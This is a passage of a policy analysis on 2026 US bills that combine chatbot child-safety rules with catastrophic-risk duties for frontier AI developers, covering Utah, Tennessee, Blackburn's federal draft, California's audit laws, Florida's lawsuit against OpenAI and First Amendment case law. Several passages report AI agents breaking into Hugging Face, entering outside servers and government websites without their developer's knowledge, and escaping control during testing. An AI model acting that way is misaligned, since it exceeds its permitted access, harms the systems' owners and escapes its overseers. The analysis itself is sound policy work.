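The bill's main duties fell on large frontier developers. The text, in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defined these as companies that had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Each would have had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risk. The bill defined that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would help cause a single incident with more than 50 deaths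 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this in one of three ways:

- helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The plan had to explain how the company decided that a model's abilities were dangerous, what it did about them and how it used outside testers. It also had to cover the risks of models the company used only internally and how it protected unreleased models from theft.

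A developer would also have needed a child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The plan would have covered the risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or severe emotional distress.

Many of the bill's other provisions applied to both plans. Companies would have to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a model and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers to children or catastrophic risks. Only the catastrophic-risk part required quarterly reports on internal use.

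Fiefia told the story of Adam Raine when he presented HB 286 to a House committee, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026). Like Raine's father, he blamed a model rushed out to keep up with a competitor. Haste affects testing for both child safety and catastrophic risks, so it made sense to regulate them together. The bill would have required the company to publish a summary of how it had tested for each.

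But the bill set no minimum standard for those tests. Fiefia told the committee that he had already removed mandatory outside audits and the creation of safety standards. A company could have complied by following a weak plan, as long as it described the plan honestly.

The child-safety half also had a gap, because it required a child protection plan only from large frontier developers. The bill would probably not have covered Character.AI, the app Megan Garcia and Jane Doe testified about. Fiefia's drafters seem to have written the child protection duties for the companies they already wanted to regulate for other reasons.

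Andrew Wood, representing TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that the bill "improperly conflates" child-safety obligations with highly technical requirements for frontier models. The bill separates the two more than this suggests, since each plan has its own section and definition of risk. A developer without a popular chatbot would have needed only the public safety plan.

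### Who supported it, and how it stopped

The committee approved HB 286 on January 27 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) show the coalition behind the bill. Fiefia presented it with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes such bills. Seven people then spoke in favour, six of them representing organisations concerned with children or parents, including Utah Parents United and the Digital Childhood Institute. TechNet and the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, opposed it.

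A bill's child-safety provisions can evidently attract people who then campaign for the whole bill. Jennie DeSerio believes that TikTok's recommendations drove her son Mason to suicide in 2022. Utah's HB 286 did not cover video feeds, but she and eight other parents wrote to the state's leaders asking them to revive it, calling it "one of the most important AI safety bills in the country," according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026).

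When Utah's HB 286 reached the House floor, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, which holds a bill on the calendar without a vote. On February 12 the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before Snider's motion. The dates in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill-tracking record, show that the motion came first, with the House setting the bill aside on February 5, so the memo cannot explain the first delay. Private pressure might explain it, because Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported on February 15 that officials had spent two weeks urging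 Fiefia to drop the bill. According to its source, they offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had exempted child safety from his campaign against state AI laws. Half of HB 286 arguably fell within that exemption, but the memo did not distinguish between the two halves. According to KUER (2026), McKell said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. Such concerns apply more naturally to rules about weapons and cyberattacks than to a plan for protecting teenagers.

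Utah's own leaders raised more specific objections. House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and entered "troubling" regulatory territory that needed more time. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore objected that it shaped a widely applicable technology, whereas Utah had preferred to regulate particular products. Both objections apply mainly to the catastrophic-risk half of the bill. HB 286 died without a floor vote when the session ended on March 6.

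Critics outside the legislature put Schultz's complaint more harshly. *The AI Safety Racket*, published in the partisan newsletter Dossier, accuses activists of using children to smuggle AI regulation into Republican states. Very little in HB 286 was hidden, since its opening description mentions frontier models and its first plan concerns catastrophic risk. But the charge is easier to believe when a sponsor introduces such a bill with the story of one boy's death.

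Fiefia also had a leadership-backed bill, HB 438, that dealt only with chatbots. It would have banned responses that encouraged self-harm, required referrals to crisis services and limited the use of minors' data. It passed the House 68–1 on February 20, then failed in the Senate 12–15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), an AI-written summary of the day's session, reports that opponents thought the definition of a companion chatbot might cover education and mental health tools.

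Fiefia's bill without the catastrophic-risk duties, HB 438, got a floor vote in both chambers but did not become law. The comparison with HB 286 is imperfect because HB 438 set rules for how companies' chatbots must behave, while HB 286 mostly required companies to publish plans. A senator could reasonably prefer HB 286's approach.

### Tennessee removes one half

Republicans Jason Zachary and Ken Yager sponsored Tennessee's "Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act" as HB 1898 in the House and SB 2171 in the Senate. Like Utah's bill, it required frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk. But it required child-safety plans from a separate category of "large chatbot providers", so it could cover companion apps from companies that were not frontier developers. This made the child-safety provisions more useful and also easier to separate from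 the catastrophic-risk provisions.

Zachary presented both to the House Commerce Committee as "the AI protection bill", according to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models*. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that three House panels approved the bill, including its catastrophic-risk duties, in March with no votes against (7–0, 20–0 and 11–0).

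Yager emphasised child protection, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 24, "Dear to my heart, it protects children," according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Two weeks later, he supported an amendment in the Senate's commerce committee that removed the rules for frontier models. Members asked whether the bill was consistent with federal guidance, and Yager said the White House had suggested narrowing it (Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), also AI-written). The committee approved the narrower bill 6–3.

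A second account supports Yager's. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which helped present Utah's bill, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the Tennessee bill and legislators had incorporated its feedback (StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026)).

On April 16 the House adopted the same amendment by 92–1 and passed the bill 94–0. According to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), the rewritten bill covered chatbots with at least a million monthly users, run by companies with annual revenue of at least $25 million. Companies would have to publish a child safety plan, summarise their assessments before adding a new model and report incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The maximum penalty was $50,000 per violation. The definition of a child safety risk still referred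 to a frontier developer's model, as in the original bill.

The Tennessee bill failed even after half of it was removed. The Senate had sent its version back to committee the day before the House voted, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists that version as dead on April 24.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, had argued against the child-safety half as well. The White House's March 2026 policy framework left states free to protect children through "laws of general applicability", such as those against fraud or child sexual exploitation. NetChoice said a requirement that only large chatbot operators write a safety plan did not qualify, because the rule was specific to AI. On that reading, the federal exemption for child safety would protect hardly any of the chatbot laws states have been passing.

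| Bill | Contents when legislators voted | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Child safety and catastrophic risk | House committee 8–0 | No floor vote |
| Utah HB 438 | Child safety | House 68–1, Senate 12–15 | Failed |
| Tennessee HB 1898, March text | Child safety and catastrophic risk | House panels 7–0, 20–0, 11–0 | Rewritten in April |
| Tennessee HB 1898, April text | Child safety | House 94–0 | No Senate floor vote |
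| Tennessee SB 2171, April text | Child safety | Senate committee 6–3 | Returned to committee, then died |

The vote tallies offer little evidence that the child-safety provisions won votes that the catastrophic-risk provisions lacked. The only recorded defeat was of HB 438, which covered child safety alone. However, HB 438 lost in a full-chamber vote, which the combined bills never faced. Their committee votes are weak evidence of support, because a legislator can let a bill out of committee as a courtesy to its sponsor and expect someone else to stop it.

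In Tennessee, three legislative panels approved the catastrophic-risk provisions without dissent, and a few weeks later 92 members agreed to delete them. The deletion is more revealing than the earlier votes because it suggests that legislators had no strong preference about whether to keep the duties.

### Illinois

Two Illinois bills had the same title as Tennessee's but went further than Utah's by including third-party audits of large frontier developers (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*). The Senate version went to a panel on AI and social media in February (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). The House version returned to the Rules Committee on March 27 after missing a deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026).

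Illinois did enact duties for frontier developers later in the year through another bill, SB 315. Democrats control its legislature, and a memo from the Trump White House would presumably have less influence on them than on Republicans in Utah.

### Weak vehicles, federal pressure and short sessions

A child-safety bill can help catastrophic-risk duties become law only if the bill itself is likely to pass, and the ones in Utah and Tennessee were less likely to pass than their House votes suggested. In both states, a child-only bill won near-unanimous approval in the House but did not get through the Senate. Tennessee's legislature also approved a chatbot bill from two Democrats, Raumesh Akbari and Harold Love, but only after a committee had replaced its rules with a study of how the state might regulate AI.

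Federal pressure better explains why the catastrophic-risk duties were dropped first. Yager attributed the cut to the White House, and in Utah the administration opposed the combined bill by name while legislative leaders kept backing the child-only one. Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety advocate, told Axios that the memo had caused enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom HB 286 (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). But McKay wanted the bill to pass and had reason to blame outsiders. Schultz and Cullimore could have objected independently of the White House, and Utah's earlier AI laws follow the approach Cullimore described.

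Lack of time explains the failure of the child-only bills better than that of HB 286, which was on the House floor with a month left in Utah's 45-day session. PRIA lists three new versions of HB 438 dated March 5, the day the Senate rejected it, which left little time to settle a dispute over a definition. The Tennessee bill died nine days after the Senate sent it back to committee.

None of these cases is a clean test of whether child protection helps catastrophic-risk duties pass. A clean test would require a chamber to reject the duties on their own and then pass them together with child protection. No chamber in Utah or Tennessee voted on the duties alone, so nobody knows how many votes they would have won. Given who testified in Utah, the combined bills probably got a friendlier hearing than a bill about bioweapons would have.

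Fiefia is still pursuing HB 286 and told KSL, in *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, that he would work with industry between sessions to refine it. KSL expects a narrower bill, which would be easier to pass but might lose the same half that Tennessee's bill did.

### Blackburn's federal draft

Blackburn released the discussion draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, 2026. The draft was nearly 300 pages long, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). It included the single national standard that President Trump wanted in place of state AI laws. In April, Blackburn called it "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee" (Mitchell, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook*, 2026).

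According to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, her draft included KOSA with its duty of care, requirements for chatbots to protect children, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies. The draft would also end Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post, make it much harder to train AI on copyrighted work without permission, and require outside audits for bias against conservatives.

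Two parts of the draft applied to AI developers more generally. One was a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users when designing, developing and operating AI platforms. This would protect adults as well as children, but it might not cover the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot's help, who are not necessarily users. The draft's product-liability rules might have covered them, since the summary does not limit those rules to harms suffered by users.

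The part of Blackburn's proposal that dealt most directly with catastrophic risk was an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. It would have tested advanced systems and collected data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or use as weapons by adversaries. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a program with the same name in September 2025, so the idea already had support from both parties. Blackburn's summary does not mention any power to stop the release of a model that did badly in testing.

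*Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation proposed by then. Its breadth was also its weakness. ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026) objects that several of the child-safety provisions had little to do with AI and would set back the debate over protecting children. The copyright rules alone would have given every large AI developer a reason to fight the bill. The evaluation programme may have been among the less controversial parts, so the draft's fate doesn't show that the programme cost Blackburn support.

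By June, Blackburn was working with the White House on a smaller package. Stan describes it as KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in exchange for three years of preemption of state AI laws. It kept the two bills Blackburn had championed for years and the preemption the White House wanted. Neither Stan nor Roll Call lists the evaluation programme or the duty of care for AI developers as part of the package. In Tennessee, too, the sponsor kept the child-safety provisions and dropped the rules for frontier models.

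KOSA then went through the Senate Commerce Committee in August as a standalone bill. Government evaluation of models, which had been removed from Blackburn's package, reappeared in September in the Senate negotiators' draft, which would let the federal government block a model's release. That power is much stronger than anything in Blackburn's summary.

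## Which child-safety rules could also reduce catastrophic risk, and how courts treat them

Legislators who care about catastrophic risk can address it in the same bill as child safety, as Fiefia and Zachary did, or extend a legal tool from child-safety law to cover it. The chatbot bills rely mainly on five such tools: a duty of care, independent audits, incident reporting, product liability and age assurance.

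As written, these tools mostly protect people who use a product, but some catastrophic risks arise before a product is released. A company may run a powerful model internally for months before selling access to it. Thieves may copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run it without the developer's safeguards. A model may also escape its developer's control during training or testing, as several did in a small way in 2026. The chatbot laws don't address these three dangers, but some of their tools could.

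### Duty of care

A duty of care like KOSA's would require a chatbot company to design its product with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Congress could extend the duty to protect the public as well, and add mass-casualty attacks to the list of harms. A company would then have to take reasonable precautions against people using its model to plan such attacks. Owners of chemical plants already owe a similar duty to neighbours who have never bought their chemicals.

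Such a duty would start too late to cover the three dangers that involve no customer if it applied only once a company offered a product to the public. Wording that includes "developing" a model could extend the duty to training, internal use and the security of the weights. Blackburn's March draft covered development, but only for harm to users. The Senate negotiators' September draft has its own duty of care for frontier models.

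Reasonable care is hard to define in an industry with so few companies, all moving quickly. Courts often look at what competitors do, and if every developer rushes its tests, a rushed test may look normal. But courts can still find that a common practice falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few owners supplied them at the time.

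The main ruling on a chatbot company's duty of care comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because Character.AI's maker had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the case settled in January 2026 before a jury or appeals court considered the question.

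### Independent audits

California has gone furthest with audits. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up a system for evaluating and auditing AI. The next day he signed SB 1119, which includes child-safety audits.

| | SB 1119 | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | Audits of companion chatbots that children use | State recognition for expert evaluators | A state register of AI auditors |
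| Must an AI company take part? | Yes, but until 2032 only if its revenue is at least $500 million | No | Only when another law requires an audit |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the child-safety rules | Risks from an AI system or model | Whatever the other law requires |
| Main deadline | First audits by January 2029 | State criteria by January 2028 | Register by January 2029 |

Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI models. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organizations. The main incentive to hire one is that if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit done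 to the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This gives careful companies some reason to pay for an audit but discourages careless ones from doing so.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit required by state law must register. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not punish employees who report wrongdoing, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so auditors may still be tempted to be lenient with a company they hope to join later.

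The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic group that supported both bills, called them complementary. The two bills also fit with SB 1119, though imperfectly. The Legislature wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section, one for use if AB 1405 became law and one if it did not. The version that now applies leaves out the detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 supplies them. It also leaves out a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. But AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors starts on the same day as the deadline for the first child-safety audits. A company that finished its audit before then, in 2028, might use an auditor who was not subject to detailed independence rules under either law, although SB 1119 would still require the auditor to be independent.

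The final version of SB 1119 also gives outsiders less information than an earlier one. According to the California Senate's analysis, the earlier version required companies to undergo an audit every year and send the report to the attorney general, who could share it with qualified researchers. The final version requires an audit every two years, and the attorney general normally sees only a summary.

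The register could also be used for catastrophic-risk audits without much change, because auditors face much the same conflicts of interest whether they review suicide protocols or bioweapons tests. SB 813's designation could too, because its definition of an evaluator refers to the risks of an AI system or model in general, not to children. However, the state must judge applicants by how they would assess a model "in operation", so the Legislature may need to amend the law if it wants these organisations to examine models during training.

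Audits for catastrophic risk would probably need different people from audits for child safety. A child-safety auditor reads a company's policies, interviews its staff and checks whether it tested its safeguards. An accounting firm could learn to do most of that, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a virus takes biologists, and checking whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model's weights takes security specialists. Both groups would also need much deeper access to the company than SB 1119 gives a child-safety auditor.

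Auditors would also need a lot of computing power. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the independent evaluator METR investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR's conclusions were wrong, but California would have to decide whether an auditor is independent if it can't afford to work without the developer's help. The state could avoid the problem by charging developers a fee and paying for the evaluations itself.

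SB 1119 may still help catastrophic-risk auditing by giving auditors paying customers. California's frontier law does not require outside audits, so without the child-safety law, a firm that specialised in auditing AI companies would have few guaranteed clients there. If OpenAI and its largest competitors let children use their chatbots, each should have had at least one outside auditor review its documents under a legal right of access by 2029. That would make it harder for them to argue that auditing their other risks is impractical.

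Courts have been wary of requiring companies to assess whether their content could harm children. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 children's privacy law, required online companies to report on the risk that children would encounter harmful material on their services, and to plan how to reduce it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked this requirement because it probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions about lawful content and then act as the state's censors. SB 1119's risk assessments are open to a similar challenge, since they require a company to consider whether a chatbot's words could cause a child severe emotional harm. An audit of how a company guards its model weights would be harder to challenge on these grounds.

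### Incident reporting

SB 1119 requires chatbot companies to accept incident reports from outsiders. This makes sense for child safety, because a parent or teacher is often the first to notice a problem. The requirement would be much less useful for catastrophic risk, because parents cannot report that a company has lost control of a model they have never heard of.

A law on catastrophic risk therefore has to make companies report their own incidents to the government, as California's frontier law already does for the most serious ones. Such reporting could cover all three dangers that involve no customer, because a theft of model weights or a model's escape during training is an incident whether or not the company has released the model. Tennessee's and Utah's bills included the same kind of duty for child safety. Extending it to catastrophic risk would mostly mean adding events to the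 list a company must report.

Reporting has two practical limits. First, a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) summarises Florida's allegations that OpenAI's systems entered outside servers and government websites "sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge". Second, the number of reports could overwhelm a small state office. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these may be trivial, so a useful law would need a threshold that separates a model probing a website from one copying itself outside the company's systems.

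Reporting rules usually survive in court when they require plain facts. Businesses already have to tell customers about data breaches, and the Supreme Court allows states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's services. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because it thought this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. The date someone copied a model's weights is not controversial in that way, although a company might well object to publishing it. Confidential reports to a government office would reduce that objection.

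### Product liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could sue developers in federal court for designing a system without reasonable care, failing to warn of a danger, breaking an express promise or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive their liability or limit it unreasonably, as Character.AI's $100 cap arguably did in Jane Doe's case.

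The bill would protect adults as well as children, although Hawley and Durbin made the case for liability at a hearing about dead and injured teenagers. Of the child-safety coalition's proposals, it may reach furthest beyond child safety without a rider.

Liability is nevertheless a poor fit for the worst risks. It applies only after somebody is hurt, and the victims of a large biological attack might have claims worth far more than the company. A company that expects either a $50 billion disaster or a $5 trillion one to bankrupt it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger. Product liability also depends on somebody having supplied a product. If a model causes damage while its developer is training it or using it internally, the victims would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence. If a thief steals the weights and uses the model in an attack, the developer will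 blame the thief, though victims could reply that the theft was foreseeable and the security was poor.

Conway's order in Garcia's case, again the most useful guide, allowed product liability claims over defects in the design of Character.AI's app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, on the allegation that Google had helped build its own models into the app. This could matter a great deal for frontier developers, whose models run inside thousands of other companies' products. A developer that can be liable for a component has a reason to test the model itself as well as the chatbot it sells under its own name.

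A case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University could extend this reasoning from users to bystanders. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, who was neither a child nor a ChatGPT user. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If she wins, victims of a larger attack could cite the case as precedent. To win, she would have to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference, and the gunman may have been able to plan a shooting without them.

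### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in what began largely as a consumer-protection case. The complaint describes minors addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect their data, and accuses the company of trying to win an AI arms race despite knowing ChatGPT's dangers. Uthmeier relied on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and asked the court to end what the complaint calls a "dangerous public nuisance". EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wanted, among other things, to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

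OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to a federal court in Fort Pierce, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court. The judge found no federal jurisdiction over Florida's consumer-protection claims, even though they relied on a violation of federal law, and held that "complete preemption" did not apply (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Under this rare doctrine, a federal law displaces state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

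On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, and his demands had grown. He wanted the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations, and he objected to its speaking in the first person. He also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

That last request would affect training, which the chatbot laws hardly regulate. If the court granted it in full, it could also cover models that OpenAI never sold to the public. Uthmeier's evidence for it has little to do with children. Stan reports that he cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. When those incidents became public, he already had a case in court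 against OpenAI over children's data and safety.

OpenAI's own recent actions also made the timing good. Altman had agreed that month that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, according to Lau and colleagues. Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that OpenAI had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever, but a judge may not see a public call for slower development as consent to a court order. Companies may also issue fewer warnings if they learn that prosecutors will quote them against the companies.

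Florida faces a serious difficulty with the remedy. Courts normally fit an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff is likely to prove. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, the obvious order is to stop misleading them, and perhaps to keep children off the product. Deceptive marketing in Florida would less clearly justify limits on training a model in another state. Public nuisance fits better because it concerns dangers to the whole community, but courts disagree about extending it this far. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid marketing. Even a sympathetic judge would have to decide what an adequate guardrail is without a statute to consult.

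Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation, so the court has yet to address the question. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, see the case as a possible test of how far states can restrict AI companies while the federal government declines to. The case already shows that a Republican official can start with children's safety and end up asking for one of the strictest controls on AI development that anyone in American government has proposed. Republican leaders in Utah, by contrast, would not accept even published safety plans.

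Even if the injunction fails, the lawsuit could produce useful evidence about frontier models. Each side can demand the other's documents, and OpenAI's records of how it tested a model before release would be relevant to whether it had told the truth about safety.

### Age assurance

Of the five tools, age assurance is the least useful against catastrophic risk. It requires a chatbot company to find out which users are children and exclude or protect them. A person trying to make a biological weapon is much more likely to be an adult, and checks on users don't affect a model that is stolen or used only inside the company.

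The closest equivalent for catastrophic risk would be an identity check for people who want to use a model's most dangerous abilities. A developer might let a virologist at a known laboratory ask questions that it would refuse from an anonymous account. The GUARD Act's method could support this, because a company that has seen a government ID knows more than a person's age. California's method is better for privacy, but it would not help a company vet virologists because the company receives only an age bracket from the user's device.

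The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted to apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. It requires the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling purpose.

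*Paxton* does not settle whether states can require age checks for chatbots. The majority relied on minors having no right to see the sexual material in question. But minors do have a right to read most of what a general assistant writes, such as an explanation of photosynthesis or an opinion about the president. Social media laws raise the same problem. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent for social media while a lawsuit by NetChoice continued, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A law that requires age verification only for sexual role play is therefore much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that covers every conversation with a companion chatbot.

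### Rules about content and rules about testing

Courts have said much more about social media than about chatbot laws, most of which are less than a year old. They have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Garcia's case, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it was. Character.AI's lawyers had compared the output to video games and other expressive works, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway wanted them to explain why words that a language model strings together count as expression. She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so a court that agreed with her might still strike down a chatbot law for violating that right.

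Both sides can draw on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether this would still be true if a company left the choice to an AI. A chatbot company can reply that its staff spend months shaping how a model talks. This argument might be awkward for OpenAI in the shooting case, because the more its employees chose what ChatGPT would say, the more a jury might hold them responsible for it.

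If chatbot output counts as speech, the rules most at risk are those that depend on what a chatbot says, such as SB 1119's rules on flattery and romantic interest. A court would have to read the conversation to know whether a company had broken these rules, which suggests that they regulate content. The limits on time and notifications are safer. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit let California keep most of a law restricting personalised feeds for minors, but blocked a rule that hid the number of likes on a post, because the court saw that rule as regulating content.

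Rules about testing are generally less exposed to First Amendment challenges, but they are not immune. California's design code required only assessments and plans, and it still lost in court because companies had to assess lawful content. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring companies to measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, instead of whether it might say something offensive or upsetting. Testing whether a model will give instructions for making nerve gas is closer to assessing content, but the government has a far stronger interest in preventing mass murder than in preventing flattery. Developers could also argue that a model's code is speech, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Security requirements would probably survive that argument because they do not depend on what the code expresses.

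Catastrophic-risk rules are less popular than child-safety rules, but the most important of them would be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, an advantage their supporters seldom mention. Courts have repeatedly blocked online child-safety laws that legislatures passed almost unanimously.

### What happens to a rider if the main provision falls

If a legislature adds testing duties for frontier developers to a chatbot law and a court strikes down the chatbot rules, that ruling would not automatically invalidate the testing duties. Judges ask whether the rest of the law can work on its own and whether the legislature would have wanted it to. Many laws include a severability clause stating that the rest should remain in force. SB 1119 has one, according to the text in GovBuddy. Even without such a clause, federal courts usually try to save what they can of a law.

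A carelessly drafted rider can still be blocked along with the child-safety rules it depends on. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the assessments in California's design code, it also blocked a provision giving companies time to correct violations, because that provision depended on the assessments. A rider is safest with its own definitions, deadlines and penalties. Utah's HB 286 came close to this, with separate sections for its two safety plans. A frontier rule that simply told SB 1119's auditors to examine bioweapons too would be more fragile, since those auditors exist to check compliance with the child-safety rules. If a court struck down most of those rules, the auditors would keep their legal powers but have little to audit.

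Courts are more likely to delay a child-safety law than to strike it down completely. Industry groups often sue before a law takes effect and ask for an injunction against all of it, which a judge may grant while deciding which parts are valid. A rider attached to rules on child-safety testing, data or liability would be less likely to be delayed this way than one attached to a list of things a chatbot must not say.

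The table below assumes that a legislature has extended each tool beyond children and written it as well as it reasonably could.

| Tool | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Models used only inside a company | Theft of weights | Loss of control during training | Position in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Yes, if it protects the public | Yes, if it covers development | Yes, if it covers development | Yes, if it covers development | One trial judge accepted it for a chatbot; no appeal |
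| Independent audits | Yes, with expert testers | Yes, with access to those models | Yes, by checking security | Partly, if auditors come before release | Strong for security; weaker for assessments of lawful content |
| Incident reporting | After the event | Yes, if the company notices | After the event | Yes, if the company notices | Strong for plain facts |
| Product liability | After the event, if victims can prove the cause | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably not | One trial judge accepted it for design defects |
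| Age assurance | A little, if it becomes an identity check | No | No | No | Upheld for pornography; uncertain for general chatbots |

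## Child safety as a bargaining term in the fight over state AI laws

Congress could preempt most state AI laws, making them unenforceable, with one sentence in a federal statute. Republican leaders and the White House have been trying to do this since 2025. Their opponents' most effective argument has been that preemption would cancel state laws protecting children. In June 2026 the White House tried to address this objection by offering to support federal child-safety laws in exchange for preemption. The outcome will also determine whether states can keep their laws on catastrophic risk.

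### The ten-year moratorium

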